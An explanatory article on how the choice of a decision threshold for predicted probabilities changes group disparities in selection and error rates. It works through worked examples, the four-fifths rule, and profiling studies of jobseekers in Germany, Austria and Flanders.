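# How the choice of decision threshold changes group disparities when predicted probabilities allocate resources

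## Scores, thresholds and the people they select

A decision threshold is the cut-off that turns a predicted probability into a yes-or-no decision. Organisations use one when they have more candidates for a resource than they can or want to serve. A bank lends to applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is high enough, and a hospital offers a care programme to the patients it predicts are most likely to fall seriously ill. The predicted probabilities are often distributed differently across groups, such as women and men, so a single threshold selects a larger share of one group than of the other. The size of that difference depends on the threshold, so the same model can select nearly equal shares of two groups at one threshold and very different shares at another.

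*Decision-Centric Fairness* (De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a phone company that wants to keep its customers to explain how such systems allocate resources. The company has records of how much each past customer called, what plan they had and whether they left within the year. It fits a model to these records, and the model gives each current customer a score from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that they will leave. The company chooses a threshold, t, and sends a discount only to customers whose scores are above it.

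The outcome here is leaving, which is called the positive class even though the company doesn't want it. For a loan, the outcome is usually repayment, so a high score favors the applicant.

Groups can fare differently even if the company doesn't know anyone's sex or ethnicity. If a pattern of phone use that predicts leaving is more common in one group, that group will get more of the discounts. De Vos and colleagues class this as indirect discrimination, as distinct from direct discrimination, in which the decision uses the protected characteristic itself.

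The score and the threshold come from separate choices, often months apart. De Vos and colleagues point out that an organisation often sets the threshold only after training the model, because it does not know until then how many fraud investigators will be free, or because it wants to tune the threshold for profit once the campaign starts.

### Two ways to set a threshold

Costs and benefits can fix a threshold directly. Suppose a discount that goes to a customer who would have stayed anyway loses the company €20. A discount that goes to a customer on the way out gains it €60 on average, after the price of the discount and allowing for those who leave regardless. Write c for the loss from a wrong selection, b for the gain from a right one and p for the customer's probability of leaving. The expected gain from sending the offer is

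p × b − (1 − p) × c,

and this is positive exactly when

p > c / (c + b).

With the phone company's figures, the threshold is 20/(20 + 60), or 0.25. It pays to send the discount even to some customers who will probably stay, because a wasted offer costs little. By contrast, a lender that loses €900 on a default and earns €100 on a repaid loan needs a repayment probability above 900/1,000, or 0.9, before it lends.

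The threshold can differ from person to person. Keeping a customer with an expensive contract might be worth €180, which lowers that customer's threshold to 20/200, or 0.1. De Vos and colleagues mention such differences in customer value as one reason thresholds vary in practice.

The formula works only if customers leave at the rate their scores predict. If just 15% of the customers with a score of 0.25 leave, each offer to them loses €8 on average (0.15 × 60 − 0.85 × 20), so the company has set its threshold too low.

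The other source of thresholds is limited capacity. If the company has a budget for only k discounts, it ranks its customers by score and gives discounts to the top k. The threshold is then the k-th customer's score. The company doesn't choose that number directly, and it changes with the budget and the pool of customers.

Taking the top k is the best way to fill a fixed number of places if the only aim is to reach as many leavers as possible. If the company has picked someone with a score of 0.4 and passed over someone with a score of 0.6, swapping them raises the expected number of leavers it reaches by 0.2. It can repeat such swaps until nobody outside the selection has a higher score than anybody inside it. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, prove that when scores take a limited number of values, the best rule selects everyone above the cut-off and nobody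 below it, and draws lots among people at the cut-off if there are too few places for all of them.

Most organisations face both limits, and the higher threshold applies. If 700 customers have scores above 0.25 and the budget covers 1,000 offers, the company should stop at 700, since every further offer loses money. If 3,000 customers have scores above 0.25, the budget covers only the 1,000 with the highest scores, which puts the threshold above 0.25.

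### Measuring who gets what

Ten customers, five in group A and five in group B, are enough to show the standard measures. The company sends an offer to everyone with a score above 0.5. The fourth column shows what each customer would do without an offer, which the company can normally learn only from customers who didn't get one.

| Customer | Group | Score | Would leave? | Offer at t = 0.5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
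| A1 | A | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| A2 | A | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| B1 | B | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| A3 | A | 0.6 | no | yes |
| B2 | B | 0.6 | no | yes |
| A4 | A | 0.4 | yes | no |
| B3 | B | 0.4 | yes | no |
| A5 | A | 0.3 | no | no |
| B4 | B | 0.2 | no | no |
| B5 | B | 0.1 | no | no |

Five rates for each group follow from this list.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
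| Base rate | share of the group that has the outcome | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Selection rate | share of the group with scores above t | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| True positive rate | share selected among those who have the outcome | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| False positive rate | share selected among those who do not | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Precision | share with the outcome among those selected | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

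In this example, the selection rate happens to equal the base rate in both groups. The base rate describes the customers, so it stays the same when the company changes its threshold t. The other four rates depend on t.

The selection gap is the difference between the two selection rates, here 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The selection ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. Demographic parity means that the selection rates are equal, so the gap is 0 and the ratio is 1. Equal opportunity means that the true positive rates are equal, so the same share of the customers who are about to leave gets the offer in each group. The offers to the ten customers meet neither criterion, since the selection rates differ and two-thirds of A's leavers get the offer, compared with half of B's.

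Which errors hurt people depends on what the organisation is allocating. A false positive in a retention campaign gives a customer a discount they did not need, while one in fraud detection puts an innocent person under investigation.

People disagree about which of these equalities matters, if any does. De Vos and colleagues say that the choice between demographic parity and equal opportunity depends on the evaluator's assumptions and worldview. Demographic parity disregards any difference in base rates, which makes sense to someone who thinks past injustice produced the difference. Equal opportunity accepts the recorded outcomes and requires only that people with the same outcome have the same chance of being selected. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object to making any such formula the goal. They find that a college that adheres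 to popular formal definitions of fairness can end up with a class that is both less diverse and less academically prepared than if it had aimed for diversity and preparation directly. Their argument is against making a zero gap the goal, and the gap can still be used as a measurement.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known benchmark for the selection ratio is the four-fifths rule from American employment law. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) sets it out in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The rule divides the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group by that of the group with the highest rate. If the ratio is below 0.8, federal enforcement agencies generally regard the result as evidence of adverse impact. The hiring procedure then counts as discriminatory under the guidelines unless the employer can validate it, for example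 with data showing that test scores correlate with job performance.

The 0.8 threshold is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. Larger differences may not count if they are based on small numbers, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical. The phone company's ratio of 0.67 is below the threshold, but it comes from ten people, and one more offer to group B would raise it to 1. With numbers that small, the EEOC allows evidence from a longer period or from use of the same procedure elsewhere.

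The guidelines also distinguish between an employer setting a pass mark on a test and ranking candidates by their results, which correspond loosely to the two kinds of threshold. Where ranking has the greater adverse impact, evidence that is good enough to justify the pass mark may not justify the ranking.

The rule lost much of its official backing during 2026. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encouraged race-conscious decisions, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its own regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC then planned to rescind the guidelines with effect from January 2027, which would not change how other agencies apply them. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports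 that the vote was 2–1 on 8 December 2026 and that liability for disparate impact remains under Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. An employer whose procedure selects far fewer people from one group can therefore still face a claim. Whatever its legal standing, 0.8 is a convenient benchmark for selection ratios.

### Calibration, and two populations to calculate with

Calibration is a property of the scores and doesn't depend on the threshold. Scores are calibrated if 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome, and likewise for every other value. They are calibrated within groups if this holds for each group separately, so that 30% of the people in A with a score of 0.3 have the outcome, and so do 30% of those in B. A company that uses the cost formula needs scores that are at least calibrated overall, for the reason given above. If they aren't also calibrated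 within groups, they may overestimate one group's risk and underestimate the other's.

One consequence makes calibrated scores easy to work with. As Benger and Ligett show in a line of algebra, the average of the scores must equal the base rate. The ten customers satisfy this much: A's scores add up to 3.0 and three of its members would leave, B's add up to 2.0 and two would. (Ten people are far too few to check calibration properly, which takes many people at each score.)

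Two idealised populations show the effect of thresholds when the scores have no such flaws. In both, groups A and B are the same size and the scores are calibrated within each group, so any gap between the groups comes from how their scores are distributed rather than from errors in the model.

In the unequal-risk example the groups differ in how common the outcome is. A's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so their average, and hence A's base rate, is 1/2. B's scores have density 2(1 − x), which is highest at 0 and falls in a straight line to nothing at 1. The average is

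∫₀¹ x · 2(1 − x) dx = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3,

and that is B's base rate. With 1,000 people in each group, A has 100 people with scores below 0.1 and another 100 with scores above 0.9. B has 190 and 10.

In the unequal-information example, the outcome is equally common in both groups, but the organisation knows less about one of them. A's scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, while B's are spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75. Both groups have an average score and a base rate of 1/2. The phone company might have ten years of records on A's customers and a few months on B's. With so little information about B, a calibrated model has to keep its predictions near the group's average. With no information at all, it would give everybody in B a score of 0.5, and those scores would still be calibrated because half of the group would leave. In the example, nobody in B has a score above 0.75, although as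 many people will leave in B as in A.

### Only crossings count

A change in a score alters a decision only if it moves the score across the threshold. In the example of the ten customers and the threshold of 0.5, suppose a new version of the model adds 0.2 to the scores of B4 and B5, raising them to 0.4 and 0.3. Group B's average score would rise from 0.40 to 0.48, closer to A's 0.60, but the same customers would get offers. If the new version instead added 0.2 only to B3's score, the average would rise by half as much, to 0.44, but B3 would move from 0.4 to 0.6 and get an offer, which would eliminate the selection gap.

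If the company has a budget of exactly five offers, B3 can gain one only if A3 or B2 loses theirs. All three customers now have a score of 0.6, and only two offers are left for them.

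## How the gap in selection rates moves with the threshold

Moving the threshold changes decisions the same way changing a score does, by putting someone on the other side of the line. For the ten customers, the selection gap is 0.20 at a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.65 excludes A3 and B2, who both have scores of 0.6, so each group loses one offer and the gap stays the same. At 0.75, B1 is also excluded, which leaves group B with no offers and group A with two, and the gap is 0.40. At 0.85, A2 is excluded too, and the gap is back to 0.20. Above 0.9, nobody gets an offer and the gap is 0.

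When the rising threshold passes a member of B, A's lead in selection rate grows by 20 percentage points, and when it passes a member of A, the lead shrinks by the same amount. So whether the lead grows or shrinks depends only on which group's scores lie just above the threshold, not on the lead's current size.

### Slopes and crossings

The same rule holds for large groups, with densities in place of individual customers. Write S_A(t) and S_B(t) for the selection rates at threshold t, and f_A(t) and f_B(t) for the densities, which measure how thickly each group's scores lie around t. The selection gap is

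G(t) = S_A(t) − S_B(t).

Raise the threshold by a small amount h. Group A loses about f_A(t) × h from its selection rate and group B loses about f_B(t) × h, so the gap changes by the difference between the two losses. Its slope is

G′(t) = f_B(t) − f_A(t).

Raising the threshold widens A's lead in selection rate if B has the higher density of scores at the threshold, because B then loses a larger share of its members, and narrows it if A has the higher density. The gap therefore peaks where the two densities cross. It is zero where the selection rates are equal, and if the rates cross there, the lead passes to the other group.

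Almost everyone passes at a threshold of 0 and nobody passes at 1, so the gap in selection rates is zero at both ends. If the two groups' score densities cross only once, the gap rises to a single peak and then falls, and the same group has the higher selection rate at every threshold in between. For each group to have the higher rate at some thresholds, the densities must cross at least twice, because the signed gap needs both a peak above zero and a trough below it.

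This happens when one group's scores are bunched in the middle and the other's are spread out, as in the unequal-information example. At a threshold of 0.25, all of B passes but only three-quarters of A does. At 0.75, a quarter of A passes and none of B does. At 0.5, half of each group passes, so someone who checked only that threshold would find demographic parity.

De Vos and colleagues plot the two densities alongside the parity gap at every threshold, which makes such coincidences visible. They also repeat Han and colleagues' warning that a slight change in the threshold can bring back a disparity that seemed to be gone. How much of it returns depends on the slope of the gap, which is the difference between the two densities. At 0.5 in the unequal-information example, B's density is 2 and A's is 1, so moving the threshold by 0.05 in either direction opens a gap of 0.05.

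### The same gap with different ratios

In the unequal-risk example, A's scores are spread evenly, so its selection rate is 1 − t. B's is

∫ₜ¹ 2(1 − x) dx = (1 − t)².

The gap between them is

G(t) = (1 − t) − (1 − t)² = t(1 − t),

and the selection ratio is (1 − t)²/(1 − t), or 1 − t. The densities, 1 and 2(1 − t), cross at t = 0.5, and that is where the gap peaks, at 0.25. They cross only once, so A leads at every threshold between 0 and 1.

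| Threshold | A's selection rate | B's selection rate | Selection gap | Selection ratio (B/A) | Rejection ratio (B/A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The gap in selection rates is 0.09 at thresholds of both 0.1 and 0.9, but group B fares much worse relative to group A at the higher threshold. With 1,000 people in each group, a threshold of 0.1 selects 900 from A and 810 from B, while a threshold of 0.9 selects 100 from A and 10 from B.

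Above a threshold of 0.5, the gap narrows but the ratio keeps falling. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removes 100 of A's 200 places and 30 of B's 40. The gap narrows because A loses more places, and the ratio falls because B loses a larger proportion of its places. The slope of the gap depends on the difference between the groups' densities at the threshold, while the change in the ratio depends on each group's density divided by its selection rate. That quotient is 1/(1 − t) for A and 2/(1 − t) for B, so a small increase in the threshold always removes twice as large a proportion of B's places as of A's.

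The four-fifths rule requires the ratio of the groups' selection rates, here 1 − t, to be at least 0.8, so the model meets it only at thresholds up to 0.2. At 0.2 the organisation selects 72% of the people in the two groups combined. An organisation that can't serve that many will fail the rule with this model, even though the model's scores are calibrated within each group.

The last column of the table compares rejection rates. A's rejection rate is t and B's is 1 − (1 − t)², or t(2 − t), so B's rate is 2 − t times A's. As the threshold rises, this ratio falls towards 1, so the groups appear to become more equal, even though the selection ratio falls from 1 towards 0.

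Suppose a lender's applicants had these scores. With a threshold of 0.1, the lender could correctly report that B's members get loans 0.9 times as often as A's, well above four-fifths, and a critic could correctly report that they are turned down 1.9 times as often. If the lender then raised the threshold to 0.9, B would look much worse off relative to A by the ratio of selection rates and much better off by the ratio of rejection rates, though neither the applicants nor the model had changed. The absolute gap is 9 percentage points whether it is measured in selections or rejections, but it doesn't reflect the fall from 810 to 10 in the number of B's members who get loans. A report that gives a single ratio should therefore include both groups' selection rates, so that readers can calculate the gap and both ratios.

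Even with calibrated scores, the gap can also be larger than the difference in base rates. The base rates here are 1/2 and 1/3, a difference of about 0.17, but the gap at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.25. Only the average gap over all thresholds has to equal the difference in base rates. Somebody with a score of 0.7 passes every threshold below 0.7, which is 70% of the thresholds between 0 and 1, so a group's selection rate averaged over all thresholds is its average score. With calibrated scores, that is its base rate. In the unequal-information example the base rates are equal, so the gap must average zero. B has the higher selection rate at thresholds below 0.5 and A has the higher rate above it, and these differences cancel.

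### German jobseekers under three policies

Public employment services provide a test of these rules on real scores. Many are trying out or already use statistical profiling, which predicts who will be out of work for a long time so that staff can offer those people training, hiring subsidies or other help early. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021) built such models for Germany and compared the groups the models would select under different policies. They used data on real people but simulated the decisions, because Germany leaves profiling mostly to caseworkers.

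The data came from a 2% random sample of administrative records that cover about 80% of the German labor force but exclude self-employed people and civil servants. In the sample, 303,724 people had 643,690 episodes of unemployment between 2010 and 2016. Of these episodes, 15.2% lasted more than a year, the German legal definition of long-term unemployment. The team trained its models on 20,000 episodes from each of the years 2010 to 2015 and tested them on all 89,710 episodes that began in 2016. The models used 157 predictors, including age, education, work history and details of the last job, but not gender or nationality.

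Gradient boosting was the most accurate of the four types of model. It adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors remaining after the earlier ones. Given one episode that became long-term and one that didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the long-term one 77% of the time.

Kern and colleagues then applied three policies to the scores. One selects the 10% of episodes with the highest predicted risk, another the top 25%, and the third the middle 50%. Each policy fixes the share of episodes selected, and that share determines the threshold. The researchers assumed that selected jobseekers would be eligible for support.

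For the boosted-tree model trained on 2010–2015, the selection rate of non-German jobseekers minus that of Germans was −0.06 under the top-10% policy, −0.12 under the top-25% policy and +0.23 under the middle-50% policy. The corresponding difference in actual long-term unemployment was −0.02. Using the same scores, the agency would favor Germans if it helped the people at highest risk and non-Germans if it helped those in the middle.

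The top quarter and the middle half don't overlap and together make up the top 75%, so their gaps add up, and selecting the top 75% would give a gap of about +0.11. The reversal therefore also occurs with an ordinary threshold, if the agency sets it low enough, and doesn't depend on the unusual step of leaving out the people at highest risk.

Each group's selection rate follows from the capacity, the gap and the non-German share of episodes, which was 20.5% in 2016. If the capacity is c and the gap is d, the German rate is c − 0.205d and the non-German rate is c + 0.795d. These rates are approximate because the published gaps are rounded.

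| Episodes selected | Gap, non-German minus German | Non-German rate | German rate | Selection ratio (lower/higher) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10% by risk | −0.06 | 5% | 11% | 0.47 |
| Top 25% by risk | −0.12 | 15% | 27% | 0.56 |
| Middle 50% | +0.23 | 68% | 45% | 0.66 |
| Top 75% by risk (calculated) | +0.11 | 84% | 73% | 0.87 |

The group with the higher selection rate changes as the threshold falls because non-Germans' risk scores are concentrated in the middle, much like group B's in the unequal-information example. About 15% of non-German episodes are in the top quarter by risk, 68% in the middle half and 16% in the bottom quarter. For Germans the shares are about 27%, 45% and 27%. An agency that lowers the threshold from the highest scores therefore selects a larger share of Germans at first. In the middle half, the selection rate for non-Germans rises faster and overtakes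 the rate for Germans. In the bottom quarter, the rate for Germans rises faster, and the gap shrinks to zero when everyone is selected.

Kern and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in the center and skewness of the two distributions. Their plot of the gap over the full range of thresholds has the shape the slope rule predicts. Non-Germans have the higher selection rate at low thresholds and Germans at high ones, and the difference shrinks again at the very highest.

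The four types of model differ in where the lead changes. The last column below is again the sum of the two before it.

| Model, trained on 2010–2015 | Top 10% | Top 25% | Middle 50% | Top 75% (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | −0.07 | +0.01 | +0.20 | +0.21 |
| Penalized logistic regression | −0.06 | −0.09 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Random forest | −0.06 | −0.13 | +0.19 | +0.06 |
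| Boosted trees | −0.06 | −0.12 | +0.23 | +0.11 |

An audit at one capacity can't show which model treats the groups more equally at another. At a capacity of 10%, the four models have almost the same gap. At 25%, plain logistic regression is close to parity, while the random forest has a gap of −0.13. Someone choosing a model by its gap at 25% would pick logistic regression, which is the least accurate of the four and has the largest gap at 75%.

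Germans are selected at higher rates at the top mostly because non-German men are selected at low rates. With the boosted trees, the selection rate for non-German men was 0.08 lower than for everyone else at the top 10% and 0.17 lower at the top 25%, while the rate for non-German women was 0.01 lower and about equal. Education accounts for part of the pattern. Among people with a high school diploma, the gaps between non-Germans and Germans were −0.03, −0.07 and +0.19, smaller than the overall gaps but with the same signs.

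### How much of the gap is the model's doing?

In *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact*, Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with a second test year, 2015, and with models that did use gender and nationality, and found the same reversal. They also argue that the models exaggerate the real difference between the groups, and that the strictest policy, the top 10%, reflects it most accurately because a strict threshold selects the cases with the most confident predictions.

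A simpler reason for the small gap at 10% is that selection rates can't be far apart when an agency selects so few people. Even if the top 10% had contained no non-Germans, the gap would have been only −0.13. In the boosted-tree results for 2016, however, the ratio of selection rates shows a larger disparity at 10% than at 25%. The non-German selection rate was 0.56 times the German rate at the top 25% and 0.47 times at the top 10%. About 11% of non-German episodes and 13% of German ones became long-term, a ratio of 0.83, so the strictest policy was the furthest from the ratio in actual outcomes.

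The size of the gaps is also not enough to show exaggeration, because calibrated scores can produce a gap of 0.25 between groups with identical base rates, as in the unequal-information example. The German difference in outcomes is small, at −0.02, but it limits only the average gap over all thresholds, in which large positive and negative gaps can cancel out.

Kern and colleagues also found that the models were less accurate for non-Germans, and that the two high-risk policies missed a larger share of the non-Germans who went on to long-term unemployment than of the Germans who did. That matters to the people missed, whatever the cause. But error rates can differ between groups even when scores are calibrated within each group. Kern and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so they can't separate mistakes in the scores from the effect of applying one threshold to two differently shaped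 distributions.

The distinction would affect what an agency should do. If the model underestimates the risk of non-Germans, better predictions would give them more places among the top 25%. If the scores are right and non-Germans are rarer among the people at highest risk, the gap will remain as long as the agency serves those people.

An agency may change its capacity for reasons unrelated to fairness. In the German data, going from the top 10% to the top 25% raised the share of long-term cases that the boosted trees identified from 29.2% to 57.6%. Precision fell from 37.4% to 29.6%, so a larger share of the support would go to people who would have found work within a year anyway. The same change doubled the gap in selection rates between Germans and non-Germans.

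Recent work treats such choices as part of system design. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses 553,980 German unemployment spells to ask how much screening capacity an agency must add to reach most of the people at high risk when its predictions are imperfect. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) uses German profiling as an example of how better predictions sharpen the ranking while capacity stays fixed. It asks whether making more data available for profiling would be worth the cost, and analyzes the welfare side of that trade-off. The two investments could have very different effects on a group whose scores are bunched in the middle. More capacity moves the threshold towards those scores, while better predictions may spread them out and put more of the group's members at the top.

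There is still little direct evidence on group gaps in this field. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025), which studies how algorithms could assign unemployed people in Switzerland to programs, describes systematic research on the fairness of such assignments as limited.

### Supporting the people in the middle

The German team included the middle-50% policy because Austria's employment service planned to concentrate its help on people with middling prospects. The reasoning is that people with good prospects will find work without much help, while those with poor prospects may not find it even with help. As Kern and colleagues describe the system, it estimates each jobseeker's chances of employment over a short and a long period. The short-term score is the chance of at least three months' employment within the next seven months. The service then sorts people into three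 groups. It gives the top group less intensive support, focuses its programs on the middle group, and refers most of the bottom group to an outside institution.

A policy of this kind has two thresholds, a lower one t₁ and an upper one t₂. The share of a group that falls between them is the share above t₁ minus the share above t₂, so the gap in who gets support is

G(t₁) − G(t₂).

Selecting people whose predicted probabilities fall in a band between two thresholds can favor a group that would have the lower selection rate under any single threshold. In the unequal-risk example, A has the higher selection rate at every threshold, but a band from 0.1 to 0.5 selects 40% of A and 56% of B. A band from 0.5 to 0.9 selects 40% of A and only 24% of B, so moving the band up the scale reverses the advantage.

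Women in the German study were in a similar position to A. The boosted trees selected them more often than men in the top 10% (by 0.03) and the top 25% (by 0.07), but less often in the middle 50% (by 0.03). Adding the gaps for the top 25% and the middle 50% puts women ahead by about 0.04 in the top 75%. Between non-Germans and Germans, however, the group selected more often changed from one threshold to another, as well as between a threshold and a band.

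In the Austrian model, being a woman, being older, having a health impairment or being a citizen of a country outside the EU lowers the short-term score. A lower score can move somebody from the top group into the middle group, which gets more support, or from the middle group into the bottom group, which gets less. Whether a disadvantaged group gains overall depends on how many of its members make each move. In a 2020 analysis summarized by Kern and colleagues, Allhutter and colleagues argue that marginalized people are more likely to land in the bottom group and so get less support. The Austrian service disputed the charge of discrimination. Kern and colleagues point out that the same model could give women a better chance of support than men if the service prioritized people with the lowest prospects, and a worse chance if it prioritized the middle group.

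The middle-50% policy also treated similar people less consistently. Kern and colleagues compared the decision for each episode with the decisions for the five episodes with the most similar predictors. A score of 1 would mean that these neighbors always got the same result. The boosted trees scored 0.93 under the top-10% policy, 0.89 under the top-25% policy and 0.77 under the middle-50% policy. Part of the drop occurs because two people are more likely to get different results when a policy selects half of everyone than when it selects a tenth. Random selection would give scores of about 0.82, 0.63 and 0.50. The middle-50% policy also has two cutoffs, and people with nearly identical records can fall on opposite sides of either.

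### Flanders, where a low score means high risk

In Flanders, the group with foreign roots was at the other end of the distribution. VDAB, the Flemish employment service, uses a model whose score is the estimated chance of finding work within six months (Desiere, Van Landeghem and Struyven, 2018, *Wat het beleid aanbiedt aan wie*, "What policy offers to whom"). A low score therefore means a high risk, and the service would flag people below the threshold. Raising the threshold flags more people, whereas in the German study it selects fewer.

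Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, compared this model with simpler ways of finding people at high risk. Among jobseekers who found work, those of foreign origin were 2.6 times as likely as those of Belgian origin to have been wrongly flagged as high risk at the threshold where the model was most accurate.

*The profiling system of the PES in Flanders using artificial intelligence*, a conference presentation (Struyven, 2020), contains the figures behind this number. They cover 288,765 people who registered with VDAB in 2016. All three methods compared flag the same share of these people, 33.8%, so the differences between methods come only from how they rank people.

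| Method of flagging 33.8% of jobseekers | Accuracy | Wrongly flagged, Belgian origin | Wrongly flagged, foreign origin | Ratio (foreign/Belgian) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 50.2% | 34.0% | 34.1% | 1.00 |
| Everyone with low skills | 58.0% | 23.2% | 42.9% | 1.85 |
| Model score below 45% | 66.0% | 14.8% | 38.9% | 2.63 |

The percentages of people wrongly flagged are false positive rates, the share flagged among those who found work. The model wrongly flags a smaller share of both groups than the low-skills rule does. The ratio of the foreign-origin rate to the Belgian-origin rate still rises from 1.85 to 2.63, because the Belgian rate falls by more than a third and the foreign rate by less than a tenth. As with rejections, the size of the change depends heavily on which ratio is used. Among jobseekers who found work, the low-skills rule correctly leaves unflagged 57% of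 those of foreign origin and 77% of those of Belgian origin, a ratio of 0.74. Under the model the shares are 61% and 85%, and the ratio hardly changes, at 0.72. The difference in percentage points shows an intermediate change, rising from about 20 to 24.

The presentation doesn't list how often the model flags each group overall, but we can estimate this from its other numbers. A random method that flags 33.8% of people is right about 33.8% of those who stay out of work and 66.2% of those who find work. Its accuracy was 51.5% for people of Belgian origin and 45.8% for people of foreign origin, so about 45% of the Belgian group and 63% of the foreign group did not find work within six months. Combining these base rates with the model's accuracy and errors in each group gives selection rates of about 27% and 58%. The gap in selection rates is about 31 percentage points, compared with about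 18 points for the base rates.

Struyven adds that when the threshold is so low that the model flags only a few people, most of them are of foreign origin, and the measured discrimination is high. The unequal-risk example shows the same pattern if group A stands for the higher-risk jobseekers of foreign origin. With groups of equal size, A's share of the people selected at a threshold of t is 1/(2 − t), which is just over half when nearly everyone is selected and ten-elevenths when t is 0.9. The German result was the reverse, with non-Germans underrepresented among the few at highest risk.

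The two studies don't contradict each other. The Flemish study compares people by origin and predicts six months without a job, while the German study compares them by nationality and predicts more than a year of unemployment. The base rates differ too. Jobseekers of foreign origin in Flanders were much more likely than others to stay out of work, while non-Germans in Germany were slightly less likely than Germans to become long-term unemployed. A service therefore can't infer the direction of its own gap from another country's study, even one that uses a similar model for the same purpose.

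A threshold will not necessarily keep selecting the same share of people. About a third of the people who joined VDAB's register in 2016 had scores below 45%. The Brussels Times' *Unemployed jobseekers in Flanders rise by 3%* gives VDAB's breakdown of 221,775 unemployed people already on the register: 18% had more than a 50% chance of finding work within six months, 28% had a chance between 35% and 50%, and 55% had a low chance. A threshold of 45% would flag more than half of them. Low scores are more common on the register than among new arrivals because people with high scores tend to find work and leave sooner.

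Researchers in the two countries also disagree about whether selection is an advantage. In the German study, the group selected less often is disadvantaged, because selection gives access to support. In the Flemish study, the group wrongly selected more often suffers discrimination. Struyven notes that the answer depends on whether a flag leads to support or to monitoring. Kern and colleagues similarly warn against reading the higher selection rate of non-Germans under the middle-50% policy as a benefit, because some programs don't help participants and compulsory attendance can burden someone who would soon have found a job.

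## Why error rates differ between groups at a shared threshold

Error rates usually differ between groups even when the scores are calibrated within each group and the same threshold applies to everyone. The Flemish researchers found that a model wrongly flagged 39% of jobseekers who had found work in one group and 15% in the other. This gap does not by itself show a fault in the model. The groups' different base rates can still contribute to it, even though the comparison includes only people who found work.

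### What goes into an error rate

Among 100 people with a calibrated score of 0.7, 70 have the outcome and 30 don't. If the threshold is below 0.7, these people add 70 true positives and 30 false positives to their group's count. Adding up the contributions from every score above the threshold, and dividing by the number of people in the group who have or lack the outcome, gives

TPR(t) = ∫ₜ¹ x f(x) dx / ∫₀¹ x f(x) dx,

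FPR(t) = ∫ₜ¹ (1 − x) f(x) dx / ∫₀¹ (1 − x) f(x) dx,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and f is the density of the group's scores. Both are selection rates in which some people count for more than others. High scores weigh more in the true positive rate and low scores weigh more in the false positive rate. The numerators include everybody above the threshold, however far above it, and the denominators include the whole group, so both rates depend on the group's entire risk distribution.

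In the unequal-risk example, A's density is 1 and its base rate is 1/2, so its true positive rate is (1 − t²)/2 divided by 1/2, or 1 − t². For B the numerator is

∫ₜ¹ 2x(1 − x) dx = 1/3 − t² + 2t³/3.

Dividing by B's base rate of 1/3 gives 1 − 3t² + 2t³, which factors into (1 − t)²(1 + 2t). The other rates are derived the same way.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap (A − B) | Where the gap peaks |
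| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | 1 − t | (1 − t)² | t(1 − t) | t = 1/2 |
| True positive rate | 1 − t² | (1 − t)²(1 + 2t) | 2t²(1 − t) | t = 2/3 |
| False positive rate | (1 − t)² | (1 − t)³ | t(1 − t)² | t = 1/3 |
| Precision | (1 + t)/2 | (1 + 2t)/3 | (1 − t)/6 | t = 0 |

The slope rule explains the order of the peaks. The false positive gap is the gap in selection rates among people without the outcome, so it peaks at the threshold where the two groups' score densities for those people cross. These people tend to have low scores, and their densities cross at 1/3. People with the outcome tend to have high scores, and their densities cross at 2/3, so the false negative gap peaks there.

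| Threshold | Selection gap | True positive gap | False positive gap | Precision gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The measure with the largest gap between groups therefore depends on the threshold. Precision has the largest gap below 1/6, the selection rate between 1/6 and 1/2, and the true positive rate above 1/2. If the organisation raises its threshold from 1/3 to 2/3, the gap in false positive rates halves, from 0.148 to 0.074, while the gap in true positive rates doubles, from 0.148 to 0.296. Two auditors would disagree about whether this change made the system fairer if one tracked only false positive rates and the other only true positive rates.

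### People far from the threshold

The organisation in this example holds both groups to the same standard. With a threshold of 0.5, a person with a score of 0.51 gets the offer and a person with a score of 0.49 doesn't, whichever group they belong to. A double standard would show up in how the organisation treats people right at the threshold, whom economists call marginal. Error rates also average over everyone else, so they can differ between groups without a double standard, a problem known as infra-marginality.

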